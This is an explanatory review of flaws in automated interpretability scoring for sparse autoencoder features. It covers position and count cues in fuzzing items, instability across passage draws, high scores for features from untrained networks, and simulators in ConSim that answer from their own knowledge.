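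## Rules that score well without reading the explanation

A vague label can pass a test that has no passage to expose it. Some tests have a more basic flaw. Their software builds the items in a way that reveals the answers, so a rule can score well without any label. In an October 2026 preprint, Chen measured how well such rules score on public evaluation data.

An explanation-free rule uses only an item's construction, meaning the positions of the tokens, the marks on them and the passage each one belongs to. It uses neither the explanation nor the words of the text. Language benchmarks have had similar problems. In 2018, researchers found that models tested on whether a second sentence follows from a first could often answer correctly without seeing the first.

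The data came from four sources: Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs, OpenAI's release of GPT-2 XL neurons, and items that Chen built with two current tools, SAEBench and EleutherAI's delphi. All but the SAEBench items contain a cue that a rule can use.

### A fuzzing item on Neuronpedia

Most of the evidence concerns one SAE, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, because Chen found no other with a large number of stored runs. Each run tests one feature on 25 passages of 17 tokens: 20 where the feature fires (the positives) and five where it doesn't. The software cuts each positive around its peak, the token with the strongest activation, so the peak is normally the ninth token, at the centre of the passage. This was the case in 91.3% of the positives for 500 randomly chosen features.

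The software then marks tokens for the scorer to judge. In a positive, it marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the peak's, which gives 1.9 marks on average. A negative has no activations to use, so the software draws positions from a random number generator, which it resets to the same seed (starting number) each time. All the negatives for a feature are therefore marked in the same places, which hardly ever include the centre.

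A positive example might have marks on tokens 9 and 10, while every negative example for the same feature has them on tokens 2, 5, 12 and 16. A language-model scorer has to compare the marked words with the label. The centre rule uses neither the words nor the label, and outputs yes whenever the ninth token is marked.

Over 1,001 stored runs on the 500 features, the centre rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that produced the runs averaged 0.838. All but one of the runs came from two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.864, and the rule did better than it on 312 runs and worse on 59. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.812, and the rule did better on 437 runs and worse on 23.

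The same crop would give away most of the answer in a simulation test. A "simulator" that predicts 1 on the centre token and 0 everywhere else gets an average correlation of 0.732 on these passages. If only centre tokens ever fired, its score would be

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\kappa^2}}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of tokens at the centre (1/17 here) and $\kappa$ is the standard deviation of the centre activations divided by their mean. With 20 positives that all peak at the same strength and five silent negatives, $\kappa$ is 0.5 and the score is 0.89. Real features get less because their peaks vary in strength and neighbouring tokens also fire. Nothing in the formula depends on the explanation.

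### Marks rebuilt from code

Neuronpedia stores the text, the activations and the scorer's verdicts, but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the current code of the program Neuronpedia runs, a modified copy of an older EleutherAI tool. No record shows which version produced the runs, but they date from early 2025 and the marking code did not change after November 2024.

The centre rule's large lead depends on an inferred seed. If the seed is wrong, only the positions of the marks in the negatives change, but the rule relies on those positions. Negatives carry 3.6 marks on average. If these fell at random on 17 tokens, one would hit the centre about a fifth of the time, and the rule would wrongly answer yes. Chen calculated that the rule's balanced accuracy would then drop to 0.880. That is still above 0.838, but the rule would beat the scorers on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, a split that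 chance could easily produce (p = 0.16).

A rule that counts marks doesn't have this weakness. According to Neuronpedia's page on the *eleuther_fuzz* score, negatives get random marks in the same proportion as positives. But the code that Chen examined gives every negative for a feature the same number of marks, which is the average number of active tokens in the positives, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, which are below the 0.3 threshold and so aren't marked in the positives. As a result, negatives have nearly twice as many marks as positives.

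The count rule answers yes unless an item has exactly that number of marks. It scores 0.969 on the same runs, regardless of where the marks fall in the negatives. This is stronger evidence than the centre rule's 0.979 that the marks reveal the answer, though it still assumes that the inferred code set the number of marked tokens.

### The cue in newer software

Longer passages remove the centre cue but not the count cue. Neuronpedia's newer runs for Gemma 2 2B use 127-token passages in which the peak can fall anywhere. The centre rule is close to useless on these passages, but negatives carry 19.9 marks on average, compared with 9.2 for positives, and the count rule does better than the scorers on 24 of the 27 runs, which cover only 12 features.

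EleutherAI's current software, delphi, has a different fault. Its passages are 32 tokens long and, by default, not centred on the peak. (The "center_examples" option works backwards, so setting it to true turns centring off.) But whenever delphi marks a negative, it marks the token at index 24 and at least one other. Only 4.3% of positives have a mark there, so the rule "yes if index 24 has no mark" separates positives from negatives almost perfectly.

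| Fuzzing items | Fixed-position rule | Count rule | Language-model scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| delphi, default setting | 0.978 | 0.944 | not run |
| delphi, centred passages | 0.491 | 0.935 | not run |

In the last row, centring also puts the peak at index 24, so both positives and negatives have a mark there and the rule fails. Another fixed mark, at index 31, then distinguishes them and gives a score of 0.994, but Chen picked that position after looking at the data.

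SAEBench does not have this problem. Its passages are centred, with 180 of 200 peaks at the same token position, but it uses them for detection and shows them without marks, so the rule cannot be applied.

The replication of delphi's sampler also found that some examples used to write a label are reused to test it. The delphi documentation describes a training set for the explainer and a separate testing set for the scorer. In the code, both draws start from the same seed, and the explainer had already seen ten of the 50 test passages for every feature. A label that describes only those ten would get credit for them in the test. Chen doesn't report how much the overlap raises scores, so the size of the effect is unknown.

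### The most that marks alone can give away

How well can any rule do if it sees only the marks? It depends on how differently the marks are distributed in positives and negatives. Let $s$ be whatever the rule looks at, such as the number of marks, and let $P_+(s)$ and $P_-(s)$ be the shares of positives and negatives that have each value. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

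$$\mathrm{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_s\big|P_+(s)-P_-(s)\big|$$

It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no value in common. Any such rule then satisfies

$$\mathrm{BA}\le\tfrac12\,(1+\mathrm{TV})$$

To see why, suppose the rule answers yes to a share $q_+$ of the positives and $q_-$ of the negatives. Its balanced accuracy is $\tfrac12(1+q_+-q_-)$. Answering yes to a value $s$ adds $P_+(s)$ to $q_+$ and $P_-(s)$ to $q_-$, so it helps only when $s$ is more common among positives than among negatives. The best rule answers yes to exactly those values, and its gains in $q_+-q_-$ sum to TV because the total excess of $P_+$ over $P_-$ at those values equals the total shortfall at the others.

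Here is an invented example with between one and three marks per item:

| Number of marks | Share of positives | Share of negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 10% | 60% |

The differences are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, so TV is 0.5 and the bound is 0.75. The rule "yes if there is one mark" accepts 60% of the positives and rejects 90% of the negatives, which averages to 0.75, the highest score any rule based on the count can reach.

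The delphi items fit the same formula. All negatives and 4.3% of positives have a mark at index 24, so TV is 0.957 and the bound is 0.9785. The measured score of 0.978 is as high as a rule that looks only at index 24 can get.

The bound also suggests a repair, which is to give the marks the same distribution in positives and negatives. TV is then 0, and every rule that sees only the marks scores 0.5. The software could do this by copying the marks of a random positive for the same feature onto each negative. Chen derived this construction but hasn't built or tested any such items. Copying the marks wouldn't remove clues in the words themselves. For example, a scorer that sees several items at once might notice that the marks in some of them always fall on similar words, and guess that those items are the positives.

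### The order of passages in OpenAI's files

OpenAI's files have no marks, but they list each neuron's ten scoring passages in a useful order, with the five that activate it most strongly first. For 400 neurons, Chen predicted 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 for every token in the rest. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations, and they beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons.

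GPT-4 couldn't have used this order because it never saw it, and Chen thought of the rule only after examining the data. The comparison still matters because the rule scores higher than GPT-4 without using any information about which token in a passage makes the neuron fire. A simulator could get the same score by recognising which passages are relevant, without finding any correct token.

A pooled correlation splits exactly into a part from within passages and a part from between them:

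$$r=\underbrace{r_w\sqrt{1-\eta^2}\sqrt{1-\hat\eta^2}}_{\text{within passages}}+\underbrace{r_b\,\eta\,\hat\eta}_{\text{between passages}}$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation after subtracting each passage's average from its true and predicted activations, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the passage averages, weighted by length. The quantity $\eta^2$ is the share of the variation in the true activations that lies between passages, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions.

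Take two passages of four tokens, with one true activation of 8:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A, true | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Passage A, predicted | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Passage B, true | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passage B, predicted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The squared deviations of the true activations from their overall average add up to 56, of which 8 is between passages, so $\eta=\sqrt{8/56}=0.378$. For the predictions, the total is 54 and the between-passage part is 18, so $\hat\eta=0.577$. The within-passage correlation $r_w$ is 0.577, and $r_b$ is 1 because passage A has the higher average in both the true and predicted activations. The within-passage part of the score is 0.577 × 0.926 × 0.816, or 0.436, and the between-passage part is 1 × 0.378 × 0.577, or 0.218. The total is about 0.65, and a third of it comes from predicting higher activations in passage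 A than in passage B.

A predictor that gives the same number to every token in a passage can score at most $\eta$. In the example, it would get 0.378 by predicting 1 throughout A and 0 throughout B. On the 400 neurons, $\eta$ averages 0.288, well above GPT-4's 0.160. Reaching $\eta$ requires knowing the true average of every passage, which no simulator does, but $\eta$ measures how much of the score is available without any token-level skill. A simulator can game the score by adding a constant to all its predictions in any passage it considers relevant. As the constant grows, the score approaches that of a pure passage-level guess, which may well be higher than the simulator's honest score.

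### Passages without the position cue

Chen first tried to remove the centre cue by joining four of Neuronpedia's snippets into one longer passage. But the peaks were then at the centres of the four pieces, and a rule that predicted activity there scored 0.496.

Cutting new passages from ordinary web text worked better. For 49 of the features, each passage was 64 tokens long, and its peak was equally likely to fall at any position. Each feature got about five passages where it fired and five random ones. Predicting activity at the centre now scores 0.003, and predicting it at the best single position for all features, chosen with hindsight, scores 0.015. Passage-level differences remain, with an $\eta$ of 0.166, because the set still mixes active and random passages.

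Anyone who repeats this has to start each text with a special token that the SAE requires. The recomputed activations had a median correlation with Neuronpedia's of 0.978 with the token and only 0.082 without it. GPT-2 produces extreme internal values at whatever token comes first, and when that token is a real word, most of the SAE's activation falls on it.

The main scorer on the new passages was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Jev rated how well each token matched the explanation on a ten-level scale. Its average simulation score was 0.331, of which 0.285 came from within passages, so it was mostly finding the right tokens. It clearly relied on the explanation to do so, because it scored only 0.013 when given another feature's explanation.

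Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, did worse but also used the explanations. With OpenAI's simulation prompt, it scored 0.194 with the right explanation and 0.019 with a wrong one. Even 0.194 is modest, since an oracle that uses the true activations to pick the best fixed position for each feature scored about the same (0.171), though no one could use that rule in practice. Two open models of Jev's type scored almost zero on OpenAI's neurons, with or without the correct explanation.

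Jev's result shows that a scorer can do well without the position cue. We can't infer much from it about the scorers people normally use, because the company behind Jev doesn't disclose the scorer's design or training data. Jev also beat GPT-4 on OpenAI's 400 neurons, with a pooled correlation of 0.197 against 0.160. Only 0.010 of that 0.037 lead comes from within passages, and the rest comes from differences between passages. Jev has no detectable lead in rank correlation. A leaderboard that ranked simulators by pooled correlation would have put Jev first mainly because it distinguishes relevant passages from irrelevant ones.

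### Shuffled explanations and missing explanations

The shuffled-explanation control scores a feature with another feature's explanation. If the score stays high, it can't have come from the explanation. The idea predates this preprint: *CoSy* (2024), a framework for evaluating explanations of neurons, compared the known labels of 50 output neurons with randomly selected labels. The known labels consistently scored high, and the random ones scored low.

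The control is easy to run, and easy to interpret when the score falls to chance, as it did for Jev. But a large fall doesn't prove that the scorer needed the explanation, because a wrong explanation can mislead a scorer that would have done well with none. Suppose a scorer has learned to predict activity at the centre but also to pick words that match the label. Given the label "legal terms" for a feature about animals, it may ignore the centre and pick words about courts and judges. Its score would then collapse, even though the items were easy to solve without any explanation.

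An experiment by Chen comes close to showing that a scorer can do well without reading the explanation. Chen trained a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters on Neuronpedia's snippets for 360 features, to predict, from a feature's explanation and a text, which tokens the feature fires on. On 100 other features it scored 0.526. The same encoder, trained from the start without any explanations, scored 0.438, or 83% of the full model's score. When given blank explanations, the full model kept only 12% of its score, which would normally suggest that it depended on the explanations.

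The two results are compatible. A model that has always had an explanation hasn't learned to handle a blank one, so blanking it out reveals little about the data. The right test is to train a new model without explanations, which measures how much of the score is available without them. This model still reads the text, so it isn't strictly an explanation-free rule. On the new passages without the position cue, the full model's score dropped by 63%, to 0.193.

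Chen therefore proposes two conditions for treating a score as evidence about an explanation. The scorer must beat the best explanation-free rule on the same items, with the set of rules fixed in advance, and its score must fall to that rule's level or below when it is given a shuffled explanation. These conditions still wouldn't catch a label that is too general, because such a label easily beats a random one.

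### Whether the scorers used the cues

These results show that the data can be gamed, but most of the evidence suggests that the scorers made little use of the centre cue. If Gemini and Llama had used the centre rule, they would have scored close to 0.98 instead of 0.86 and 0.81.

Items where the centre rule gives the wrong answer would be the clearest test, but there are very few. Among the first 50 features on Neuronpedia, each of three scorers saw 16 such items: 11 positives without a mark on the centre and five negatives with one. The scorers answered most of them correctly, accepting nine or ten of the 11 positives and rejecting all five negatives. This is enough to rule out blind reliance on the centre, but 16 items are too few to rule out occasional use.

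The evidence on the number of marks is less reassuring, because scorers did better on features where the count rule also did better, with rank correlations of about 0.3. The scorers may have been responding to items with too many marks, or some features may fire more sharply than others, which would make both the count and the explanation more useful. The data can't separate these possibilities, and the ordinary correlations are too weak to distinguish from zero.

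Chen preregistered a test of whether the cue changes the ranking of features, which matters to researchers who compare them. Jev scored 49 features on both Neuronpedia's snippets and the new passages. The cue would count as harmful if the snippet scores correlated more strongly with the centre rule's scores than with the scores on the new passages. Their rank correlation was 0.512 with the centre rule's scores and 0.732 with the scores on the new passages, so the preregistered verdict was "geometry confound present, ranking harm not shown".

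Jev's average score did fall, from 0.478 on the snippets to 0.331 on the new passages, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower. The cue may not be the only reason, since the new passages are also longer and a larger share of them are negatives.

The test did not detect harm from the centre cue, but it could easily have missed a partial reordering. It used one scorer, one SAE and 49 features, and in simulations with artificial rankings it reliably detected harm only when the cue made up at least 70% of the mixture that determined the scores. A related test checked whether the cue changes which of several explanations for a feature scores best. The same explanation scored best on both sets of passages for 36 of the 49 features. But the best explanation differed between two halves of the same set about as often as it differed between the two sets, so ten passages per feature were too few to settle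 the question.

The preprint also warrants caution because it has a single author, who plans to release the code and preregistrations only on publication. Its proofs restate known statistical results, and AI assistants helped draft and check them. Anyone can still easily verify much of the argument, for example by inspecting delphi's code for the mark at index 24 or looking at the order of passages in OpenAI's files. The centre rule's score and the claims about what scorers did with the cues are harder to check.

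### How much the settings move a score

Cues of this kind are one way in which the test setup affects a score. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Sinie van der Ben and three colleagues at ETH Zürich looked at more ordinary choices. They scored features from SAEs on two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one setting at a time: the collection of text, the random draw of passages, the explainer, and the wording of the explanation. They then compared the variation from each setting with the variation between three types of SAE. These are the shares of the total for Pythia:

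| Source of variation | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 38% | 60% | 48% |
| Draw of passages | 50% | 20% | 11% |
| Explainer | 5% | 11% | 11% |
| Wording | 4% | 8% | 29% |
| Type of SAE | 2% | 1% | 0% |

On Apertus, the type of SAE mattered more for detection, at 15%, but still far less than the text collection. The percentages are approximate because the experiments didn't cover every combination of settings, and the paper's main text gives somewhat different figures for a few of them. Even so, the pattern is a problem for papers that claim one type of SAE is more interpretable than another based on a small difference in scores. If the scores come from different text or different draws, the setup could account for the whole difference.

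Some of the variation due to text is legitimate, since a feature for programming syntax should score differently on Wikipedia than on code. There is no similar justification for scores that vary with the draw of passages. One Pythia feature got nearly identical explanations in all five draws, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.177 to 0.729, while its detection score was 0.650 every time. For both simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as random selections would. A researcher who picks the ten "most interpretable" features from one run would probably get a different ten from the next.

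The average simulation score also varied between draws, from −0.124 in one to 0.522 in another. If chance in the choice of passages affected each of the 239 features independently, the average would shift by only about 0.02, so something common to all the features in a draw must have changed. The paper attributes the instability to the test passages but doesn't identify the common factor. A shared shift wouldn't by itself change which features score highest, so the poor overlap is a separate problem.

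The results for fuzzing and simulation may not carry over to other implementations. The team calls fuzzing unreliable, partly because its scores changed when they reworded an explanation without changing its meaning. But their fuzzing scores on Pythia averaged between 0.53 and 0.57, and guessing would score 0.5. Scores that close to chance are largely noise. In their simulation test, the scorer is prompted for one number per passage, although the paper describes predictions for each token, so the test differs from OpenAI's. Jev's token-by-token rankings in Chen were much more stable, with split-half reliabilities of around 0.9 on both sets of passages. All the scores in the ETH study also come from a single scorer, Gemini Flash, and from one layer of each model.

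The team recommends repeating the scoring on several random draws before comparing SAEs. At least half of the variation in scores should come from stable differences between features, and the top features from different draws should overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. This check would reveal the instability they found, but not a centred peak or a fixed mark, because a cue present in every draw raises the score every time.

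## Single-word labels and features from untrained networks

A scoring test can give high scores to labels that reveal nothing about what a network has learned, even when the test is free of cues and stable from one draw to the next. A direct check is to explain and score the features of an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with the Pythia family of open models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In the larger models, features from untrained networks scored about as well as features from trained ones.

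### Five versions of each model

The experiments used Pythia models of five sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the network.

- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Re-randomised, including embeddings:** random numbers replace all the weights. The numbers for each weight matrix have the same mean and variance as the trained values.
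- **Re-randomised, excluding embeddings:** the same, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings and the matrix that turns its final activations into predictions.
- **Step 0:** the model as its developers initialised it, before any training.
- **Control:** the trained model, but with fresh random noise in place of the embedding every time a token occurs. The word "black" enters as one random vector here and as an unrelated one in the next sentence, so the network can't know which word it has received.

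The researchers then trained separate SAEs on each version of the network, even when the network itself was random. They used the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions, and 32 features were active on each token.

Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE, then used each label to perform the fuzzing test. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 0.5 is chance.

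### The scores

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the ROC curves for the trained version and the three random versions overlap, while the control is near chance. The detection results are similar. In the smallest model, the random versions score relatively low, but the gap between them and the trained version narrows as the models get larger.

Heap and colleagues also published individual results for 16 randomly sampled features from each version of the largest model, two from each of eight layers. These average 0.85 for the trained model, 0.87 for both re-randomised versions, 0.84 for step 0 and 0.49 for the control. With only 16 features, each average is uncertain by about 0.03, so the differences among the first four mean very little, but the control is clearly lower.

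The control also helps to rule out the simpler possibility that the scorer based its answers on the placement of the marks. The same software built the fuzzing items for all five versions, so in that case the control would probably have scored above chance too.

It isn't clear why the gap depends on model size. The researchers suggest that larger models have larger SAEs, whose features are more specific and so easier to recognise. But their experiments offer little support for this. On the one-billion-parameter model, they tried an SAE with 32 times fewer features, only four of them active at a time. It reconstructed the activations much less accurately, yet its labels scored about the same. Scores did fall sharply in later layers when the SAEs were trained on only one million tokens instead of 100 million.

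### Why a random network has features to label

Only the control failed this test. It has trained weights but no consistent information about which token it was given. The random versions, which do have that information, passed without any training, so high scores in this test seem to depend on token identity and not on training.

A random network preserves token identity without training. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream instead of replacing the stream's contents, so a token's embedding is still present many layers later, mixed with the random layers' outputs. The same token always starts from the same vector, so an SAE, which learns recurring directions, will assign features to common tokens.

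In layer 24 of the fully re-randomised model, one feature fires only on "vegetables". Its label, which describes the word "vegetables" appearing consistently across the examples, scored 0.960. The label for an ampersand feature scored 1.000, and the label for a feature that fires on the token "old" in the step-0 model scored 0.971. The explainer's labels are true and would predict the features' activations on new text, but anyone could have produced them by picking a word from the model's vocabulary, without running the network.

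Heap and colleagues give a more general account of why random layers might do so little damage. Suppose the input $x$ is already in superposition, so that a few active concepts $z$ combine to produce it through a matrix of directions $D$, plus some noise $\varepsilon$. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$x = Dz+\varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Wx=(WD)\,z+W\varepsilon$$

The result has the same form as the input, with the same few concepts active and only their directions changed, from $D$ to $WD$. An SAE could in principle recover the concepts equally well from either.

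Real networks also contain non-linear steps, so the researchers passed artificial data through a small random network and trained SAEs on its outputs. The outputs for pure Gaussian noise, which contains no concepts, were almost as sparse as those for inputs built from a few active concepts. Word vectors also became sparser after passing through the network. Random networks may therefore add sparse structure as well as preserve it. The paper leaves open which effect matters more in a random transformer.

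### Measuring how many tokens a feature fires on

If random networks have mostly single-word features, the number of different tokens that activate a feature should separate the versions better than the score does. Heap and colleagues measure this with token entropy. They take the passages that activate the feature most strongly and add up its activation on each distinct token. If $q_t$ is token $t$'s share of the total, the entropy is

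$$H=-\sum_t q_t\log_2 q_t$$

The "vegetables" feature has all its activation on one token, so its entropy is 0. A feature with half its activation on "funeral", a quarter on "cemetery", and an eighth each on "mourning" and "memorial" would have an entropy of 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375, or 1.75 bits. An even spread would give 2 bits, the maximum for four tokens.

The published values for individual features run only from 0 to 0.74, even for features that fire on a wide variety of tokens, so they appear to be on a rescaled version of this measure. The following averages come from the same 16 example features per version, split into earlier and later layers:

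| Version of the 6.9B model | AUROC, layers 0–12 | AUROC, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Each number is an average over only eight features, but the entropies agree with the trend in the full samples. Entropy rises with depth in the trained model, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract things than individual words, but stays low at every depth in the random models.

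High entropy doesn't show that a feature is abstract. The control has the highest entropy overall because its features fire on unrelated tokens. Only the trained model combines high entropy with high scores. For example, one feature in its layer 20 fires on pieces of many surnames, including Dunham and Jolie. It has an entropy of 0.639, and its label scored 0.900. In the random models, features that fire on many tokens tend to have labels that fail.

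Low entropy doesn't show that a feature is trivial either. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Its entropy would be 0, although the network has to use the previous word to compute the feature. Heap and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and don't treat entropy as a direct measure of abstractness.

These examples also show why equal averages can be misleading. Features that depend on context are harder to explain and test than single-word features, which are among the easiest. In the trained model's layer 28, all five published passages for one feature mention Procter & Gamble. The explainer described it as firing on fragments of words, and this label scored 0.713, well below the score for the random network's "vegetables" label. A trained network can therefore score lower because its features are more interesting. In the later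 layers of this sample, its average is lower than that of each of the three random versions, although eight features per version are too few to be confident that the difference is real.

### Lookup tables as a baseline

Trained networks have single-word features too. Neuronpedia lists one from an SAE on GPT-2 small with the label "occurrences of the word 'to.'" Heap and colleagues say that a significant proportion of SAE features fire on one token or a handful. To credit a label with describing anything more than tokens, we need to know how well the current token alone predicts the feature.

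Bills and colleagues included this comparison in their 2023 work on GPT-2. According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues built a lookup table of a neuron's average activation on each token and used it to predict the neuron's activations. They also had GPT-4 write an explanation from the table's top entries. They plotted both baselines beside the ordinary explanations, whose scores fell in deeper layers. OpenAI says it also used the comparison to find many interesting, non-trivial neurons, such as neurons for similes.

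There is a simple formula for how well any such table can do. Let $a$ be the feature's activation and $t$ the current token. No prediction that depends only on $t$ can have a higher correlation with $a$ than

$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[a\mid t]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(a)}}$$

The numerator is the variance of the token averages, and the denominator is the variance of the activations. The table of averages reaches this limit exactly if it contains the true averages.

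Suppose "stop" occurs 10 times in 1,000 tokens, and the "stop" feature fires with strength 10 on the five occurrences that follow "don't" or "won't". The variance of the activations is 0.4975. The table predicts 5 for every "stop" and 0 for every other token, so the variance of its predictions is 0.2475. The limit is the square root of 0.2475/0.4975, or about 0.71.

The label "the word 'stop'" also gets 0.71 if the simulator follows it perfectly. A written explanation of this feature would need to score higher to show that it captures the context. For the "vegetables" feature, the limit is 1, so no explanation could improve on the table.

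The table has to be built from different text than the scoring passages. Otherwise, a token that occurs only once would have its own activation as its average, which would inflate the table's score. This baseline takes little compute because it needs no explainer or scorer. It's also harder to beat than a shuffled explanation (a label for some other feature), because the table uses the feature's real activations.

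### Random dictionaries on a trained model

The reverse experiment keeps the language model trained and makes part of the SAE random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

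1. A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions throughout training.
2. A soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
3. A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so training can only adjust the threshold at which each feature fires and what the feature adds to the reconstruction.

For the interpretability test, they sampled 200 features per SAE. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each feature from up to 15 top-activating passages. A separate copy of the model then took a detection test with 50 active and 50 inactive passages. The score is accuracy, so guessing gets 0.5.

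With one common type of SAE on Gemma, the soft-frozen version averaged 0.88 and the ordinary SAE 0.90. The paper presents this as evidence that labels can score well even when a feature's direction stays close to random. These are single runs, so the 0.02 gap could easily be due to chance.

"Close to random" understates how much these directions can learn, though. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have moved by 37 degrees and have a cosine of 0.6 with some direction that the SAE has learned. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a cosine of around 0.02. More importantly, the labels describe when a feature fires, which depends on the encoder, and the encoder was free to learn in both decoder experiments.

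The frozen encoder is the better test of whether random activation patterns can get good labels, and its scores were lower, with only about 30% of features above 0.7. Still, some random projections of a trained model's activations had convincing descriptions, which confirms that one well-explained feature is weak evidence that an SAE has learned anything.

Together, the two studies suggest that the trained encoder is responsible for much of the score. Labels still scored well when Heap and colleagues applied the encoder to random networks, and when Korznikov and colleagues paired it with nearly random output directions. Most labels did not score well when the encoder itself was random.

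Other SAE benchmarks had a similar problem. Korznikov and colleagues ran a causal test in which changing features should make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72. Because the test learns which features to change, a combination of features may be useful even if none of them means much by itself. Causal tests can therefore have this problem too, although Paulo and colleagues' intervention score did separate a trained SAE from a completely random one.

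### Results that point the other way

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, an early and influential SAE study, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of check on a one-layer transformer. Their automated scores clearly distinguished the trained model from one with random weights. The random model had many single-token features, for words such as "span", "file" and "nature". Its other features fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the team couldn't make sense of them. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens in the data.

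Heap and colleagues see this as consistent with their own results, since their smallest models also had the widest gap. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different models and scoring methods. Both found many single-token features in random networks. Their results differ on whether the average score distinguishes trained networks from random ones, which could depend on how many of the random network's features fire on a single token and how highly the test scores them.

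Board games are another exception. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its units already carry meaning. A rare word such as "serendipitous" is itself a concept, so a feature for the word looks like a feature for the idea. Nothing in a chess transcript matches a knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, as directly, so a network has to compute it.

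### A failed check or a misplaced inference

The harsher reading of these results is that the scores fail a basic sanity check. Researchers in image interpretability had already argued that a method for explaining trained networks should give different results on random ones. If an untrained network can yield an average score of 0.85, that score can't be evidence that an SAE has found what a model learned. This is a serious objection to ranking SAEs by average score, because an SAE could move up the ranking by finding more single-word features.

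On a milder reading, the scores are correct and people infer too much from them. The "vegetables" feature fires on that word, so its label is accurate. It would be strange for an accurate label to score badly because its feature came from an untrained network. Heap and colleagues allow that a random network performs a basic computation, by preserving or amplifying the sparse structure of its input, and that SAEs might describe this faithfully.

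The milder reading seems right for individual labels, since the control shows that the score falls when there is nothing to describe. But that reading doesn't support claims about learning that are based on an average score. Those claims need a comparison with a random network of the same size, scored in the same way. The comparison should include features that fire on many different tokens, because single-word features could otherwise hide a real difference.

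Neither paper claims that SAEs are useless. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and suggest that a new type of SAE should have to beat the frozen versions by a substantial margin. Heap and colleagues don't deny that SAEs capture more from trained transformers than from random ones. They tested only one family of models, relied mainly on one explainer, and measured the variation between random seeds only for the smallest model, where the gap was widest.

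## Simulators that answer from their own knowledge

Without a label, a language model can barely predict when a feature of another network fires. But when a scorer has to predict a model's answers, such as whether a film review is positive, it can often judge the review itself, so it may predict well even if the explanation is useless. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found two versions of this problem in ConSim, a test that some of them had introduced a year earlier.

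### Predicting a classifier's answers

Simulatability is how well someone can predict a model's outputs, and a useful explanation should increase it. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), designed for large comparisons, uses language models in place of human participants. The model being explained is a classifier, which assigns each text to one of a few classes. On the BIOS dataset, for example, it predicts a person's profession from a short biography.

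The explanation describes concepts, which are directions in the classifier's activations just before its final step. An SAE or an older statistical method finds these directions. For each concept, the simulator gets a few words that strongly activate it and is told how much the concept counts for or against each class.

A trial has up to three phases:

1. The simulator reads a description of the task and, in some prompts, the concepts that matter for each class.
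2. In some prompts it also reads 20 texts with the classifier's answers, which may come with an explanation of each answer.
3. It predicts the classifier's answers on 20 new texts. It gets no explanation of these, because that could give away the answer.

The score is the share of new texts on which the simulator's prediction $\Psi(x_i)$ equals the classifier's answer $f(x_i)$, whether or not that answer is correct:

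$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[\Psi(x_i)=f(x_i)\big]$$

When the classifier labels a text correctly, a simulator can predict that label by working out the correct answer from its own knowledge. ConSim therefore picks the texts so that the classifier is wrong on half of them.

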